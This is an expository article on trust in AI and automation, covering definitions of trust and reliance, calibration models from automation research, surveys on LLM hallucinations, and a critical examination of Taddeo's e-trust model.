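# Trust in AI Systems: Trustworthiness, E-Trust and Calibrated Reliance

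## What trust, trustworthiness and reliance mean

A large body of research on trust in AI systems covers when and why people depend on these systems, and whether they should. This matters in practice because people can suffer from a poor system's errors if they rely on it, or miss the benefits of a good system if they ignore it. Psychologists, philosophers, computer scientists and management scholars all work on the subject, and each group brought its own idea of trust from earlier research, such as studies of employees and managers or of pilots and autopilots. *Trust in artificial intelligence* (Lukyanenko, Maass and Storey, 2022) collected definitions from ten studies, in fields as different as blockchain and social relations, and found no consensus on what "trust" means. Some of the studies define it as a willingness, others as a set of beliefs or mutual confidence, and one as a kind of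 social capital.

An imaginary clinic can help distinguish trust, trustworthiness and reliance. It uses an AI tool to score incoming scans by urgency, and the radiologists (the doctors who read scans) start with the highest score and work down. The tool makes no diagnosis, but the order matters because a patient with a brain bleed whose scan is near the bottom may wait hours before anyone looks at it.

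### Trusting a system to do something

Trust is a relation with three parts: A trusts B to do X. A is the trustor, the party that trusts. B is the trustee, the person or system A depends on, and X is the task. "The radiologists trust the tool" omits the task, which at the clinic is to put urgent head scans near the top. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) noted that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete until someone adds "to do what?" *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) says surveys about machines should likewise specify which AI and what task.

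Trust in a system for one task does not carry over to another because the evidence for it doesn't. The tool's good record with head scans gives the radiologists little evidence of how it would sort chest X-rays, and none of whether it could decide which patients may go home. Mayer and colleagues give a human example, an employee with great technical skill whom a firm trusts with analysis but would not send to an important customer. Survey answers also vary with the task. Everett and colleagues cite a survey of 48,340 people around the world in which almost half said they would trust AI overall, but respondents trusted AI in healthcare more than they trusted generative AI (systems that produce text or images) or AI in personnel management.

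It also matters who is trusting the tool. The clinic's manager may, with good reason, trust it to keep average waiting times down, while a patient needs it to catch one particular bleed.

### Willingness to be vulnerable

Most psychological research on trust in AI draws on "An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust" (1995), which defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another ...". The trustor is willing to be vulnerable, whether or not she can watch or control the other party, because she expects that party to do a particular thing that matters to her.

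Vulnerability means that the trustor has something to lose. Willingness makes trust an attitude, so a radiologist can trust a tool that ranks scans while she is off duty and risk nothing. She takes a risk when she acts on that trust, for instance by leaving a low-ranked scan until the afternoon. If she checks every low-ranked scan within the hour, she has hardly made herself vulnerable to the tool, and Mayer and colleagues count such monitoring as a failure to take the risk. In their model, a trustor acts if her trust exceeds the risk she perceives in the situation. The outcome then changes her view of the trustee for the next time.

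Under this definition, trust also differs from predictability. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, and for that reason nobody risks telling him anything. Not every risk involves trust, either. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain without trusting the weather, because the weather is not party to a relationship. The definition covers only trustees whom the trustor perceives as acting with volition (a will of their own).

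That condition concerns what the trustor perceives, so it does not by itself exclude a scan sorter. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Philosophers who think that trust involves the possibility of betrayal mostly doubt that people are right to talk about AI this way.

Why would anyone be willing to be vulnerable? Mayer and colleagues went through earlier theories, one of which listed ten conditions of trust, and reduced them to three grounds:

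- Ability is skill within a specific domain.
- Benevolence is the trustee's wish to do the trustor good, apart from any profit to itself. Their example is a mentor who helps a younger colleague without reward and without having to.
- Integrity is adherence to principles that the trustor finds acceptable. Someone who keeps faithfully to the principle of profit at any cost lacks integrity in this sense, unless the trustor happens to share the principle.

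Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary separately. A kind mentor who does not know how the company works can harm a career, and a brilliant, honest one may feel no attachment to the person who confides in her. Too little of any one quality can undermine trust, though Mayer and colleagues do not specify how low each can go before trust fails. They also include the trustor's general propensity to trust, which determines how much she trusts before she knows anything about the trustee.

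### The same grounds in a machine

A tool has skills of a sort, but it is hard to see what its benevolence would be. In *Trust in Technology*, McKnight, Carter and Clay (2009) note that people commonly say they trust an email system to deliver their messages, and they compare trust in technology with trust in a brain surgeon. Nearly every surgeon means well, so a patient depends mainly on the surgeon's skill, which has little to do with moral agency. McKnight and colleagues argue that if trust in a surgeon's competence is real trust, so is trust in a machine's. They then recast each of the three grounds of trust so that it no longer presupposes a will. The table applies the original and recast grounds to the clinic, and supposes that a nurse sorted the scans before the tool arrived.

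| Ground in a person | What staff ask about the nurse | Ground in a technology | What staff ask about the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Can she recognise an urgent scan? | Functionality | Does it have the features to score these scans? |
| Benevolence | Does she care what happens to us and our patients? | Helpfulness | Does it offer adequate help when we get stuck? |
| Integrity | Does she keep to rules that we accept, such as sickest first? | Reliability | Does it work properly every time? |

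In *Trust in a specific technology*, McKnight, Carter and colleagues (2011) published validated measures so that researchers could study trust in technology separately from trust in people.

Functionality means nearly the same as ability, but helpfulness has almost nothing in common with benevolence. Benevolence concerns whose good the trustee is pursuing, while helpfulness, as McKnight and colleagues define it, concerns only whether the help function is adequate and responsive. Reliability covers the consistency in integrity but not the principles, although the 1995 article treats consistency as insufficient because a trustee may be consistently self-serving. If the supplier had tuned the tool to move privately insured patients a few places up the list, the tool could still have every feature the clinic wants, a good help page and no faults, whereas a nurse who did the same would lose her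 colleagues' trust as soon as they found out.

McKnight and colleagues could answer that leaving out benevolence and integrity loses nothing, because a machine has no motives. That seems right for a spreadsheet, one of their examples, but it is less convincing where an organisation with its own interests has chosen the system's aims. Singh and Mayer, in *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*, bring both qualities back by applying the 1995 definition, which Mayer co-wrote, to a trustee made up of the AI and the organisation that deploys it. Their example is a bank whose AI favours married applicants for mortgages. A married couple who object to discrimination against single people may rate the arrangement high on benevolence toward themselves and low on integrity. At the clinic, the trustee would be the tool, the management that bought it and the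 people who set its priorities, so the question about insured patients could be asked about all of them.

Other researchers keep both sets of grounds and choose between them according to how human a technology seems. In *Degrees of Humanness in Technology*, Tripp, McKnight and Lankton compared the two sets on Facebook, a recommendation agent and the database program Microsoft Access, with Facebook as the most human-like. Their later study of two technologies, *Technology, Humanness, and Trust* (Lankton, McKnight and Tripp, 2015), found that a trust measure had stronger effects on the selected outcomes when it matched how human the technology seemed. A silent scan sorter presumably belongs with the database, but a chatbot that discussed each ranking with the radiologists might not. Everett and colleagues think that sincerity hardly mattered for early algorithms but has become part of what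 people judge in systems that converse.

### Four things under one word

Trust, on the 1995 definition, is an attitude. Researchers also use the word for what people do, what a system is like, and what people believe about it. In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) give each of these its own name. They class reliance as trusting behaviour, which an observer at the clinic could see when radiologists read scans in the tool's order. Trustworthiness is a property of the tool, such as how well it actually sorts this clinic's scans and by what principles. Perceived trustworthiness is what a radiologist believes about that property.

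Authors use "trustworthiness" to mean either a quality of the trustee or the trustor's judgment of that quality. Singh and Mayer define it as the trustor's evaluation of the trustee. By this definition, an incompetent tool that everyone rates highly is trustworthy. Schlicker and colleagues avoid this problem by distinguishing "actual" from "perceived" trustworthiness.

In the simplest case, all four occur together. The tool sorts well, and the radiologists notice, become willing to depend on it, and then do so. Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches what a system can do. But each of the four can also occur without the others.

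Reliance without trust is probably common at work. If management has built the tool into the scan queue, the radiologists have no other order to work from, so they rely on it all day whatever they think of it. Singh and Mayer cite the lack of alternatives as a reason why reliance doesn't prove trust, and Schlicker and colleagues add time pressure and social conformity. Reliance without trust also occurs outside workplaces with strict rules. In *A Review of Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Lockey, Gillespie and colleagues cite research in which an agent's errors made it seem less trustworthy but did not necessarily stop users from following its instructions.

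People can trust an AI system without relying on it, sometimes for mundane reasons. A radiologist may still trust a tool she liked at her last hospital but be unable to use it because her new employer has not bought it. Or she may have the tool but read every head scan herself, because the potential harm from one miss outweighs her fairly high trust in it. Everett and colleagues report that people often say they trust an AI system but do not use it, perhaps because they are anxious about new technology or see a high risk in using it.

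A tool can be trustworthy without seeming so. Staff may distrust a tool that sorts images well because they remember a bad miss in its first week. Lockey and colleagues describe a street game in which teams often ignored entirely accurate automated advice, even though the organisers had told them that following it was vital to their progress. Conversely, everyone may trust a tool because of its certificate and polished screen, although it does badly on images from the clinic's new scanner. People notice different signs and apply different standards, so one system can look quite different to different people. Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues found that views of virtual doctors ranged from no trust to complete trust, and many participants fell in between and set conditions.

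Belief and attitude are the most similar, and some researchers doubt that anyone can separate them in practice. Still, a radiologist may accept the tool's published accuracy but be unwilling to let her patients' waiting times depend on the tool. This does not mean she distrusts it, since distrust is a separate attitude, an expectation of failure or harm. Sources disagree about the opposite case, trust without belief, as when a trainee knows nothing about the tool but is happy to depend on it. Mayer and colleagues consider this trust that comes from propensity. Lockey and colleagues say that without good reasons it is only hope or blind faith, not trust. The dispute is partly about wording, but it determines whether a questionnaire that the trainee fills in on her first morning measures trust.

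### Why the definition matters for the evidence

Three researchers studying the clinic in the same week could each report a level of "trust" and get very different numbers without any of them making a mistake. One might ask the radiologists how willing they are to depend on the tool, another might ask how accurate they think it is, and the third might count how often they follow its order. The literature has this problem. Everett and colleagues list twelve selected questionnaires, which range from three to forty items. Half include items about the system's morality. One asks people whether they like using the system, and another asks whether they understand it. Singh and Mayer object that a meta-analysis of 65 articles defined trust as a form of reliance, which leaves out why people rely. Lockey and colleagues complain that an earlier review counted studies of emotion and attraction as studies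 of trust, so it could not show what causes trust itself. The choice of measure can also change the conclusion within one study. In a cross-cultural preprint that Everett and colleagues describe, participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but they changed their judgements about equally after advice from either.

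## Calibrated reliance in the study of automation

The study of trust in machines began with research on people who supervise automatic equipment, such as plant operators and pilots, and can take over manually when they think it necessary. They lose the benefit of the automation if they take over too readily, but if they never take over, they may not be watching when it fails. Researchers therefore want people's trust to match what the automation can do, which sometimes means trusting it less.

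### Operators, pilots and false alarms

Bonnie Muir applied theories of trust between people to automated machinery and later tested her ideas. *Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments in which people supervised a simulated industrial process and could choose automatic or manual control. Participants' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. They used automation they trusted and took over from automation they distrusted. The more they trusted it, the less they monitored it. Monitoring less saves effort, but it also means that the operators who trust the automation most are the least likely to catch a fault.

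Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even when it did not affect the system's overall performance. An operator might reasonably treat a harmless fault as a warning of worse ones. But if she returns to manual control because of it, she may be giving up equipment that works as well as it did before.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley introduced the terms the field uses to describe good and bad reliance on automation. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring a process or to make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that could have helped. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate functions without regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. Because abuse can encourage both misuse and disuse, retraining the operator will not always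 correct them.

Parasuraman and Riley say that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of a thousand, and an alarm sounds for every fault but also in 1% of the hours without one. In a thousand hours it will sound about eleven times, and ten of those alarms will be false. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm will usually be right, but will also ignore it when the fault is real.

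Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) gives real cases of both errors. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and put the benefits of automation at risk.

### What trust in automation rests on

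Lee and See reviewed research on trust from several fields and built the model that most later work on calibration starts from. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine, as long as it acts on the world on the trustor's behalf. Mayer and colleagues' 1995 definition required the trustor to see a will in the trustee, but Lee and See drop this condition. They also treat that definition's "willingness to be vulnerable" as an intention rather than an attitude. In their model, beliefs lead to attitudes such as trust, which lead to intentions, which lead to behaviour such as reliance.

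A new example will help with the rest of the model. A camera system at a port gate reads the number on each container that passes, and a clerk can accept the reading or type in what she makes out on her own screen. According to Lee and See, her trust can draw on three kinds of information:

- Performance is what the automation does and has done. The clerk learns about it from how often the readings turn out to be right.
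- Process is how the automation works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. She may know that the software needs a clear contrast between the digits and the paint.
- Purpose is why the designers built the automation, and whether she is using it as they intended. Perhaps they had only daytime traffic in mind.

Performance, process and purpose correspond to ability, integrity and benevolence in a person. Lee and See accept that a machine has no intentions of its own, but point out that it embodies its designers' intentions. Purpose is therefore closer to benevolence than McKnight and colleagues' helpfulness is, and a scan sorter tuned to favour insured patients would score badly on this criterion.

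People can also infer one kind of information from another. A clerk who understands the need for contrast can expect trouble after dark without having worked a night shift. Lee and See think trust is sturdier when it is based on several kinds of information than when it is based on only one. Muir had expected trust in a machine to develop in stages, from predictability through dependability to faith, as some psychologists believe it does between romantic partners. In her experiments with Moray, faith could come first, and operators who had read a description of what the automation was for began with high trust in its purpose. Lee and See conclude that trust depends on whatever information is available and develops in no fixed order.

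People may trust automation too much or too little even when they have accurate information about it. Lee and See argue that people judge automation partly by reasoning, partly by the category they put it in and partly by feeling, and that feeling influences reasoning more than reasoning influences feeling. In one study they cite, more realistic images increased people's trust in a target-spotting aid and their reliance on its cues. In another, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted this.

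### The loop between trust and reliance

Reliance also affects trust. The clerk's beliefs about the camera system shape her trust in it, which influences whether she relies on it, and that choice affects what she learns about it. The choice also depends on factors such as her workload, her confidence in her own eyes and the risk she sees in a mistake. Even if she intends to check a reading, she may not have time.

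Because of this loop, a small difference in initial trust can grow into a large one. When automation controls a pump, an operator with slightly more trust in it leaves it on, sees it work and comes to trust it more. An operator with slightly less trust switches to manual control, so she cannot see how well the automation would have done and gets no evidence that could change her mind. Lee and See suggest that this may be one reason why trust does not recover fully when a machine's reliability improves. The clerk at the port can still judge her system, because she sees its readings even when she types in her own.

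Trust also takes time to change. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation can describe how it responds to faults. The simplest equation of this kind is

dT/dt = (C − T) / τ

where T is the operator's trust, C is the level that the automation's current capability would justify, and τ (tau) is a time constant. If C changes and then stays put, the operator closes about 63% of the gap in a time τ, so a small τ means quick adjustment. In a 1994 study by Lee and Moray, a time-series equation accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' patterns of reliance.

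*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports that automation failures changed operators' trust more than successes did, and that a success raised trust more when the operator had failed at the task herself. Muir and Moray likewise found that a machine's worst behaviour tends to determine how much people trust it. This should push trust below what average performance would justify. But people watch a machine less once they trust it, so they may miss failures that would have lowered their trust.

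### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe how well a person's trust fits a system's capability in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is how closely trust matches capability. Trust above capability is overtrust. They call trust below it "distrust", though "undertrust" is clearer, since a person can trust a machine too little without expecting it to fail. Resolution is how finely trust varies with capability, and it is poor when large changes in capability produce only small changes in trust. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular part of the system (functional specificity) or follows changes in capability over time and between situations (temporal specificity).

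Suppose the camera system reads 90% of containers correctly by day and 60% at night, and the port is equally busy day and night. Its average accuracy is then 75%. The table shows four clerks, with the accuracy each expects as a measure of her trust.

| Clerk | Expects by day (actual: 90%) | Expects at night (actual: 60%) | Average (actual: 75%) | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 75% | 75% | 75% | Specificity: her trust ignores the light |
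| Beth | 78% | 72% | 75% | Resolution: accuracy falls by 30 points and her trust by 6 |
| Carla | 80% | 50% | 65% | Calibration: her trust is 10 points too low day and night |
| Dina | 90% | 60% | 75% | None |

Ana is perfectly calibrated on average, but only because she undertrusts the system by 15 points during the day and overtrusts it by 15 at night. Her trust has low temporal specificity, which in Lee and See's usage covers changes of situation as well as the passage of time. Her resolution is also poor, since she has one level of trust for two levels of accuracy, but that doesn't show what she has overlooked, which is the change in light. Checking calibration separately for day and night would also expose the problem, if someone already suspected that the light mattered.

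Ana's misplaced trust can lead to overreliance or underreliance, depending on how well she reads the numbers herself. Suppose she goes with whichever source she expects to be right more often. If she can read 70% of the numbers correctly at any hour, she will accept every reading from the system and get 75% correct. She would get 80% if she used the system by day and read the numbers herself at night. If her own accuracy is 80%, she will ignore the system and get 80%, when using it by day would have given her 85%.

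More experience may not help her. If her trust adjusts over weeks, with τ much longer than a night, it will stay close to the 75% average however many shifts she works. She needs to learn that accuracy depends on the light. Lee and See therefore advise designers to show how past performance varied with the situation, and they cite a study in which training about situation-specific reliability made trust in decision aids for air traffic controllers more appropriate.

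Functional specificity also has limits. Muir and Moray found that distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component. So if the camera system also looked for damaged containers, a run of misread numbers might make clerks doubt its damage reports, even if those were as accurate as before.

### Why people trust the same system differently

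Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 101 papers published between 2002 and mid-2013, then extended the model in *Trust in automation*. They divided trust into three layers, each explaining a different kind of variation.

Dispositional trust is the propensity to trust from the 1995 model, applied to automation, and it may vary with culture, age, gender and personality. It explains why two clerks can disagree about the camera system on their first morning. Situational trust depends on the task and setting, including workload and risk, and on passing states such as mood and self-confidence, so the same clerk may trust the system more on one shift than on the next even though the software has not changed. Learned trust comes from experience of how the system performs, so a clerk's trust can change over months of use. McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*,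 note that for Hoff and Bashir, a system's appearance and communication style affect trust only when they change how well people think it performs.

The layers matter for calibration because they call for different remedies. If Ana saw the system's record for each night, her learned trust could improve. The record would be much less help to a tired colleague who accepts every reading because forty lorries are waiting.

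### A target that designers can test

The strongest argument for calibration is that it gives designers a standard they can fail to meet. If a supplier wants only to increase trust, any increase looks like success, even one that leads users to accept more of the system's errors. Calibration requires the supplier to compare trust with accuracy, and the comparison may show that trust should fall. Lee and See's first recommendation to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust". They also allow that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be better, if people can understand it well enough to know when to rely on it.

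Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, ran such a test with 418 people in the UK. Participants looked at 15 images of skin lesions, each with an AI system's melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the pixels that had most influenced the result. They rated their trust, and the researchers compared these ratings with the system's performance. The researchers warned some participants beforehand that slightly blurring or rotating an image could change the score a great deal. They had preregistered two predictions, that this warning would produce the best calibration and that calibration would improve with experience.

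The warning was the only introduction that reliably affected calibration, and it did so only in the ratings of individual cases. Calibration did not improve steadily with experience, but participants did not see the correct diagnoses, so this result does not show that people would fail to learn from proper feedback. The study does show that predictions about calibration can be tested, since one of them failed. Such tests need cases with a known right answer, which many decisions lack.

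### When the system adapts as well

John Lee, who co-developed the 2004 model, later decided that calibration was too narrow a goal. In *Trusting Automation*, Chiou and Lee (2021) argue that trust needs a new framing because automation has become more capable and organisations have become less hierarchical. Earlier research mostly dealt with one person supervising a machine and deciding when to step in. In their view, this neglects the relationship between people and more capable automation, as well as outcomes of the whole system, such as cooperation and resilience. They want designers to support a continuing process of trusting by making automation responsive to the people who work with it, and they say explicitly that the goal is not to calibrate trust.

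The difficulty is easier to see if the camera system learns from corrections. A clerk who distrusts it at night will correct many readings, and it may improve as a result, while a more trusting colleague would have left it at 60% accuracy. The accuracy that her trust should match now depends partly on her trust. The 2004 model includes a feedback loop, but the machine's capability in it changes for outside reasons, such as bad weather and poor maintenance. Lee and See noted that relationships between people and machines lack the symmetry of human relationships, in which each person is aware of the other's trust and responds to it.

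The objection seems right for systems that change through use, but it applies less to a scan sorter or a camera system whose software stays fixed. A clerk can still overestimate or underestimate how accurate an adaptive system is on a given night. But matching her reliance to that accuracy may no longer be her best policy, because checking more than it warrants could give her a better system next month. Responsiveness is also harder to measure than the gap between two percentages, so designers who adopt Chiou and Lee's goal may find it harder to tell when they have failed.

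McGrath and colleagues make a related argument about teams in which people and AI depend on each other over repeated interactions, for example to find anomalies in radio telescope data. They keep the earlier division of the causes of trust into the person, the technology and the setting, and add the processes and phases of teamwork. They also doubt that one list of causes fits every machine. A 2011 meta-analysis on robots found that trust depended mainly on the robot and little on the person or the setting, whereas a 2021 meta-analysis on AI found that all three mattered.

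### Language models

The clerk can see that it is dark, but users of language models (systems such as ChatGPT that generate text) often have no such sign of which questions the model will get wrong. Its hallucinations, the false statements it produces, can read as smoothly as its true ones. This makes specificity hard to achieve. It also weakens the loop, because people cannot learn from errors they do not notice.

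In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) applied Lee and See's model to a December 2024 and January 2025 survey of 192 people, nearly all in Germany or Switzerland. Among the 187 who used language models, 49% said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small decrease and 31% a significant loss. Some of the last group apparently lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example of a hallucination.

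Ryser and colleagues replace "distrust" in the model with "undertrust", to draw attention to what overcautious users miss. They also add intuition, a quick sense based on experience that an answer is wrong. The evidence for adding it is thin, since only 5% mentioned intuition or common sense as a way of spotting hallucinations. Finally, they define overtrust and undertrust as too much and too little reliance, which merges trust, an attitude, with reliance, a behaviour. Lee and See had kept the two apart.

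They conclude that people respond to hallucinations by calibrating their trust to the context. One participant trusted the information 100% when a mistake would be acceptable, but only 70% to 80% when it had to be correct. This caution is sensible, but it is not calibration as Lee and See define it, because a chatbot does not become more accurate when less is at stake. In Lee and See's model, perceived risk would affect the participant's intention to rely on an answer, even if trust stayed the same. Another participant came closer to specificity, relying on ChatGPT for everyday questions and never for complex ones in unfamiliar fields. Whether that trust was calibrated depends on how accurate ChatGPT was on each kind of question, which cannot be determined from a survey of people's experiences.

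## Taddeo's account of e-trust

Operators in automation research can take over from the machine, but someone who deals with a stranger or a program online may not be able to. In *Defining Trust and E-Trust* (2009), the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo asked whether trust can arise online. She holds that it can, because trust depends mainly on the agents and their abilities. If it depended instead on features of the surroundings, such as physical contact and social pressure, it might exist only offline. Her *Modelling trust in artificial agents* (2010) builds a model on this view. In *The case for e-trust* (2010), Taddeo and Floridi use "e-trust" for trust that develops in digital contexts or involves artificial agents, which are programs or machines that act with some autonomy in pursuit of a goal.

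### Strangers online

The case against comes from Nissenbaum (2001), in *Securing Trust Online*, who looked at what normally leads people to trust each other. She lists a person's history and reputation, character, relationship to the trustor, role and social setting. An airline passenger, for instance, trusts the pilot partly because he is on the same plane, and perhaps more because she knows how strictly pilots have to train and qualify. Online, three kinds of evidence are often missing:

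- Identity. Someone who can hide who they are has no history that others can learn from.
- Personal characteristics. A seller cannot see whether a bidder is an art dealer or a child. In 1999 a thirteen-year-old bid $3.2 million in eBay auctions, on items that included a van Gogh sketch.
- Setting. New roles such as bulletin board moderator have no settled duties, and nobody can be sure that a cheat will face any penalty.

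Taddeo reads this as an argument that e-trust is a different phenomenon from trust, but Nissenbaum is less categorical. She calls these features obstacles, and she expects the online world to thrive if people can establish a climate of trust there. She mainly argues against the idea that security technology will create that climate. She limits her essay to trustees with intentions or interests, such as people and organisations, and uses "confidence" for trust in the systems themselves.

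Taddeo finds the objections plausible but thinks they can be answered. Online shoppers already judge a website by evidence that requires no meeting, such as earlier purchases, the brand and seals of approval. Durante (2010), in *What Is the Model of Trust for Multi-agent Systems*, agrees that trust does not require human touch. Taddeo's reply deals with the lack of physical contact better than with the lack of social pressure, which helps keep people honest. Still, a long record of honest dealing suggests that something has kept the seller honest, even if it wasn't social pressure.

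### Records and thresholds

Taddeo's 2010 model begins with artificial agents that deal only with one another. She starts there because people trust for many reasons, some of them psychological, whereas a program has only the criteria that its designer set or that it learned by the designer's rules. She assumes that the agents are fully rational, meaning that each has consistent preferences and always chooses the option it most prefers. This is a reasonable simplification for a trading program, but not for agents built on language models.

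For example, a program might arrange deliveries for an online bookshop. It can send a parcel in the shop's own van, which arrives on time in 80% of cases, or hand it to a courier firm's program at the same cost. To find out which couriers are trustworthy, it divides each one's number of successful actions by its total number of actions toward the same kind of goal, here delivering a parcel on time. It then compares the result with a threshold of 0.90, set by the designer.

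| Courier | Parcels on time | Ratio | Trustworthy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 188 of 200 | 0.94 | Yes |
| Kestrel | 132 of 150 | 0.88 | No |
| Magpie | 73 of 100 | 0.73 | No |
| Wren | No deliveries yet | None | Unknown |

Each ratio applies to one kind of goal, so Heron's punctuality is no evidence that it would keep customers' addresses private.

The threshold has to be above 0.80, because a rational agent gains nothing by trusting a courier that is riskier than its own van and no more advantageous. Taddeo also sets it above the average performance (0.85 for the three couriers with records), because the agents want whatever will best help them achieve their goals.

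The comparison with acting alone makes sense, but the comparison with the average gives odd results when all the couriers are good. If they all delivered 99% of parcels on time, none would be above average, so none would count as trustworthy. An agent that wants the best courier can simply choose the one with the highest ratio.

The ratio also ignores how much evidence there is. If Wren delivers its first parcel on time, its ratio will be 1 and it will overtake Heron, which has 188 successes. Taddeo compares trustworthiness to the founding date under a firm's name, as in "Smith & Son 1878", but the ratio leaves out the length of a firm's history.

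Before that first delivery, the bookshop's program may use Wren but cannot e-trust it, just as Taddeo says Robinson Crusoe and Friday at first dealt with each other without trust. Trust comes later, if the results are good. She considers the objection that many online dealings happen only once, which would leave no time for trust to develop. She answers that the record covers what the trustee has done for anyone. The bookshop can trust Heron with its first parcel because of the 200 that Heron carried for other shops. She cites Web of Trust, a service that pools users' ratings of websites so people can check a site they have never dealt with.

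Reputation works only if Heron keeps its name, so Nissenbaum's problem of missing identity applies here too. A bad courier could escape its record by registering again under a new name. It would gain little at first, because newcomers have no e-trust, but one punctual delivery would give it a perfect ratio.

### A property of the purchase

Taddeo describes earlier accounts of trust as focusing on the trustor's beliefs. She departs in particular from Castelfranchi and Falcone's 1998 work on multi-agent systems, which, in her summary, defines trust as a probabilistic evaluation of trustworthiness. In her view, such accounts don't explain why an agent decides to trust or how trust affects its behaviour.

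Her own definition makes e-trust a property of what two agents do together. In symbols, it is

T(P(A, B, g))

where P(A, B, g) is a first-order relation: A purchases a good g from B. T is e-trust, a second-order property, which means that it belongs to the purchase rather than to A or B. The purchase has this property if A chooses to reach its goal through B's action and has rationally selected B for its trustworthiness. The same purchase could also take place without e-trust, but A would then spend time looking for information about B first.

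The usual alternative is to represent trust as a second relation, T(A, B), alongside the purchase. Taddeo objects that A would then trust B for any task, so anyone who trusted a seller on eBay would also have to trust that seller as a lawyer or an astronaut. If someone answers that A trusts B only as an honest seller, she replies that e-trust is then a property of all the sales between them, as in her definition.

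Her objection works against a two-part relation, but not against the three-part form "A trusts B to do X", which Carr, in *Trust*, treats as the standard model. The second-order form shows how trust changes a purchase, but it also makes e-trust depend on there being a purchase, or some other dealing, to change. On this account, a radiologist's trust in a tool that her new hospital has not bought cannot be e-trust, because there is no dealing for it to change. E-trust is therefore closer to reliance than the attitude that Lee and See call trust.

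E-trust saves the trustor, A, the effort of doing the task, which B does instead, and of supervising B. Muir and Moray's operators monitored less as their trust grew, but Taddeo treats the absence of supervision as part of e-trust itself, justified by B's record. Buechner, in *Trust and Ecological Rationality in a Computing Context*, likewise makes saving resources a necessary condition of moral trust.

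### Measuring trust by effort

Since an observer can measure how much time and energy a program uses, Taddeo proposes to calculate the level of e-trust from them:

y = (1 − 2x)³

Here x is the share of its resources that the trustor spends on the task, including supervision, and y is the level of e-trust. If the trustor spends a quarter of its resources, 1 − 2x is 0.5, and its cube is 0.125. The table also shows the result for the fifth power.

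| Share spent (x) | 1 − 2x | E-trust with power 3 | E-trust with power 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | −0.125 | −0.031 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A positive value means e-trust, zero is neutral, and a negative value means distrust. A trustor that distrusts another agent considers it untrustworthy and devotes substantial resources to supervising or replacing it. Researchers disagree about whether distrust is the lower end of the same scale.

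The power represents outside factors, such as how urgent the task is and how dangerous the surroundings are. Taddeo allows only odd powers, which keep negative values negative. A higher power stands for a friendlier context, where agents face fewer dangers and supervise each other less. She therefore takes a given amount of supervision there as a sign of lower trust than the same amount elsewhere.

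The equation fits Taddeo's reasoning only when the trustor spends less than half its resources. At x = 0.25, raising the power from 3 to 5 lowers e-trust from 0.125 to 0.031. At x = 0.75, the same change reduces distrust, moving the result from −0.125 to −0.031. But by her reasoning, an agent that spends three quarters of its resources should show more distrust in a friendly place than in a dangerous one.

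Taddeo also stipulates the shape of the curve. She argues that e-trust falls as resource use rises, and relates this to the mini-max rule of game theory. Under that rule, an agent chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which doesn't determine which of the many curves falling from 1 to −1 is correct. The choice of curve greatly affects the e-trust values. With the cubic curve, a trustor that uses 10% of its resources has an e-trust of 0.512, about half the maximum, while going from 25% to 75% lowers it by only 0.25. Taddeo gives no data for these values, whereas Lee and Moray tested their time-series equation against what operators did.

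The equation also gives the same result for a careless trustor as for a well-informed one. Suppose the bookshop's program gave every parcel to Magpie, the least punctual courier, without looking up its record or tracking its vans. The program would use no resources, so x would be 0 and y would be 1, the same as if it had chosen Heron on good evidence. By the definition, this is not e-trust, because the program did not select Magpie rationally.

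Taddeo could reply that the equation applies only to agents that already satisfy the definition, as hers do by design. But she also wants people who manage such systems to use it to measure the e-trust in a given relation. They would first have to check how the trustor made its choice. Otherwise, an extreme case of overtrust could get the highest score.

### From programs to people

The same contrast appears in Taddeo's example of two bank customers. R lets her bank pay her bills because she has read reviews, met an employee who made a good impression and seen every bill paid so far. G chose his bank indiscriminately and would rather run a high risk than think about whether it is trustworthy. Neither supervises the bank, so both would score 1 on the equation. Taddeo describes both customers as trusting, although G would fail the rational selection test she sets for artificial agents.

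Taddeo uses levels of abstraction, a method she takes from Floridi, to include people like G. A level of abstraction is a choice of which features of a system to describe. She compares it to looking at a city map, where the naked eye sees a general outline that could fit any city and a magnifying glass shows details that fit only one.

At the more general level, the trustor only has to consider the trustee trustworthy, and the benefit is that the relation is "advantageous for the trustor". How R and G judged their banks and what each gains are details for a lower level.

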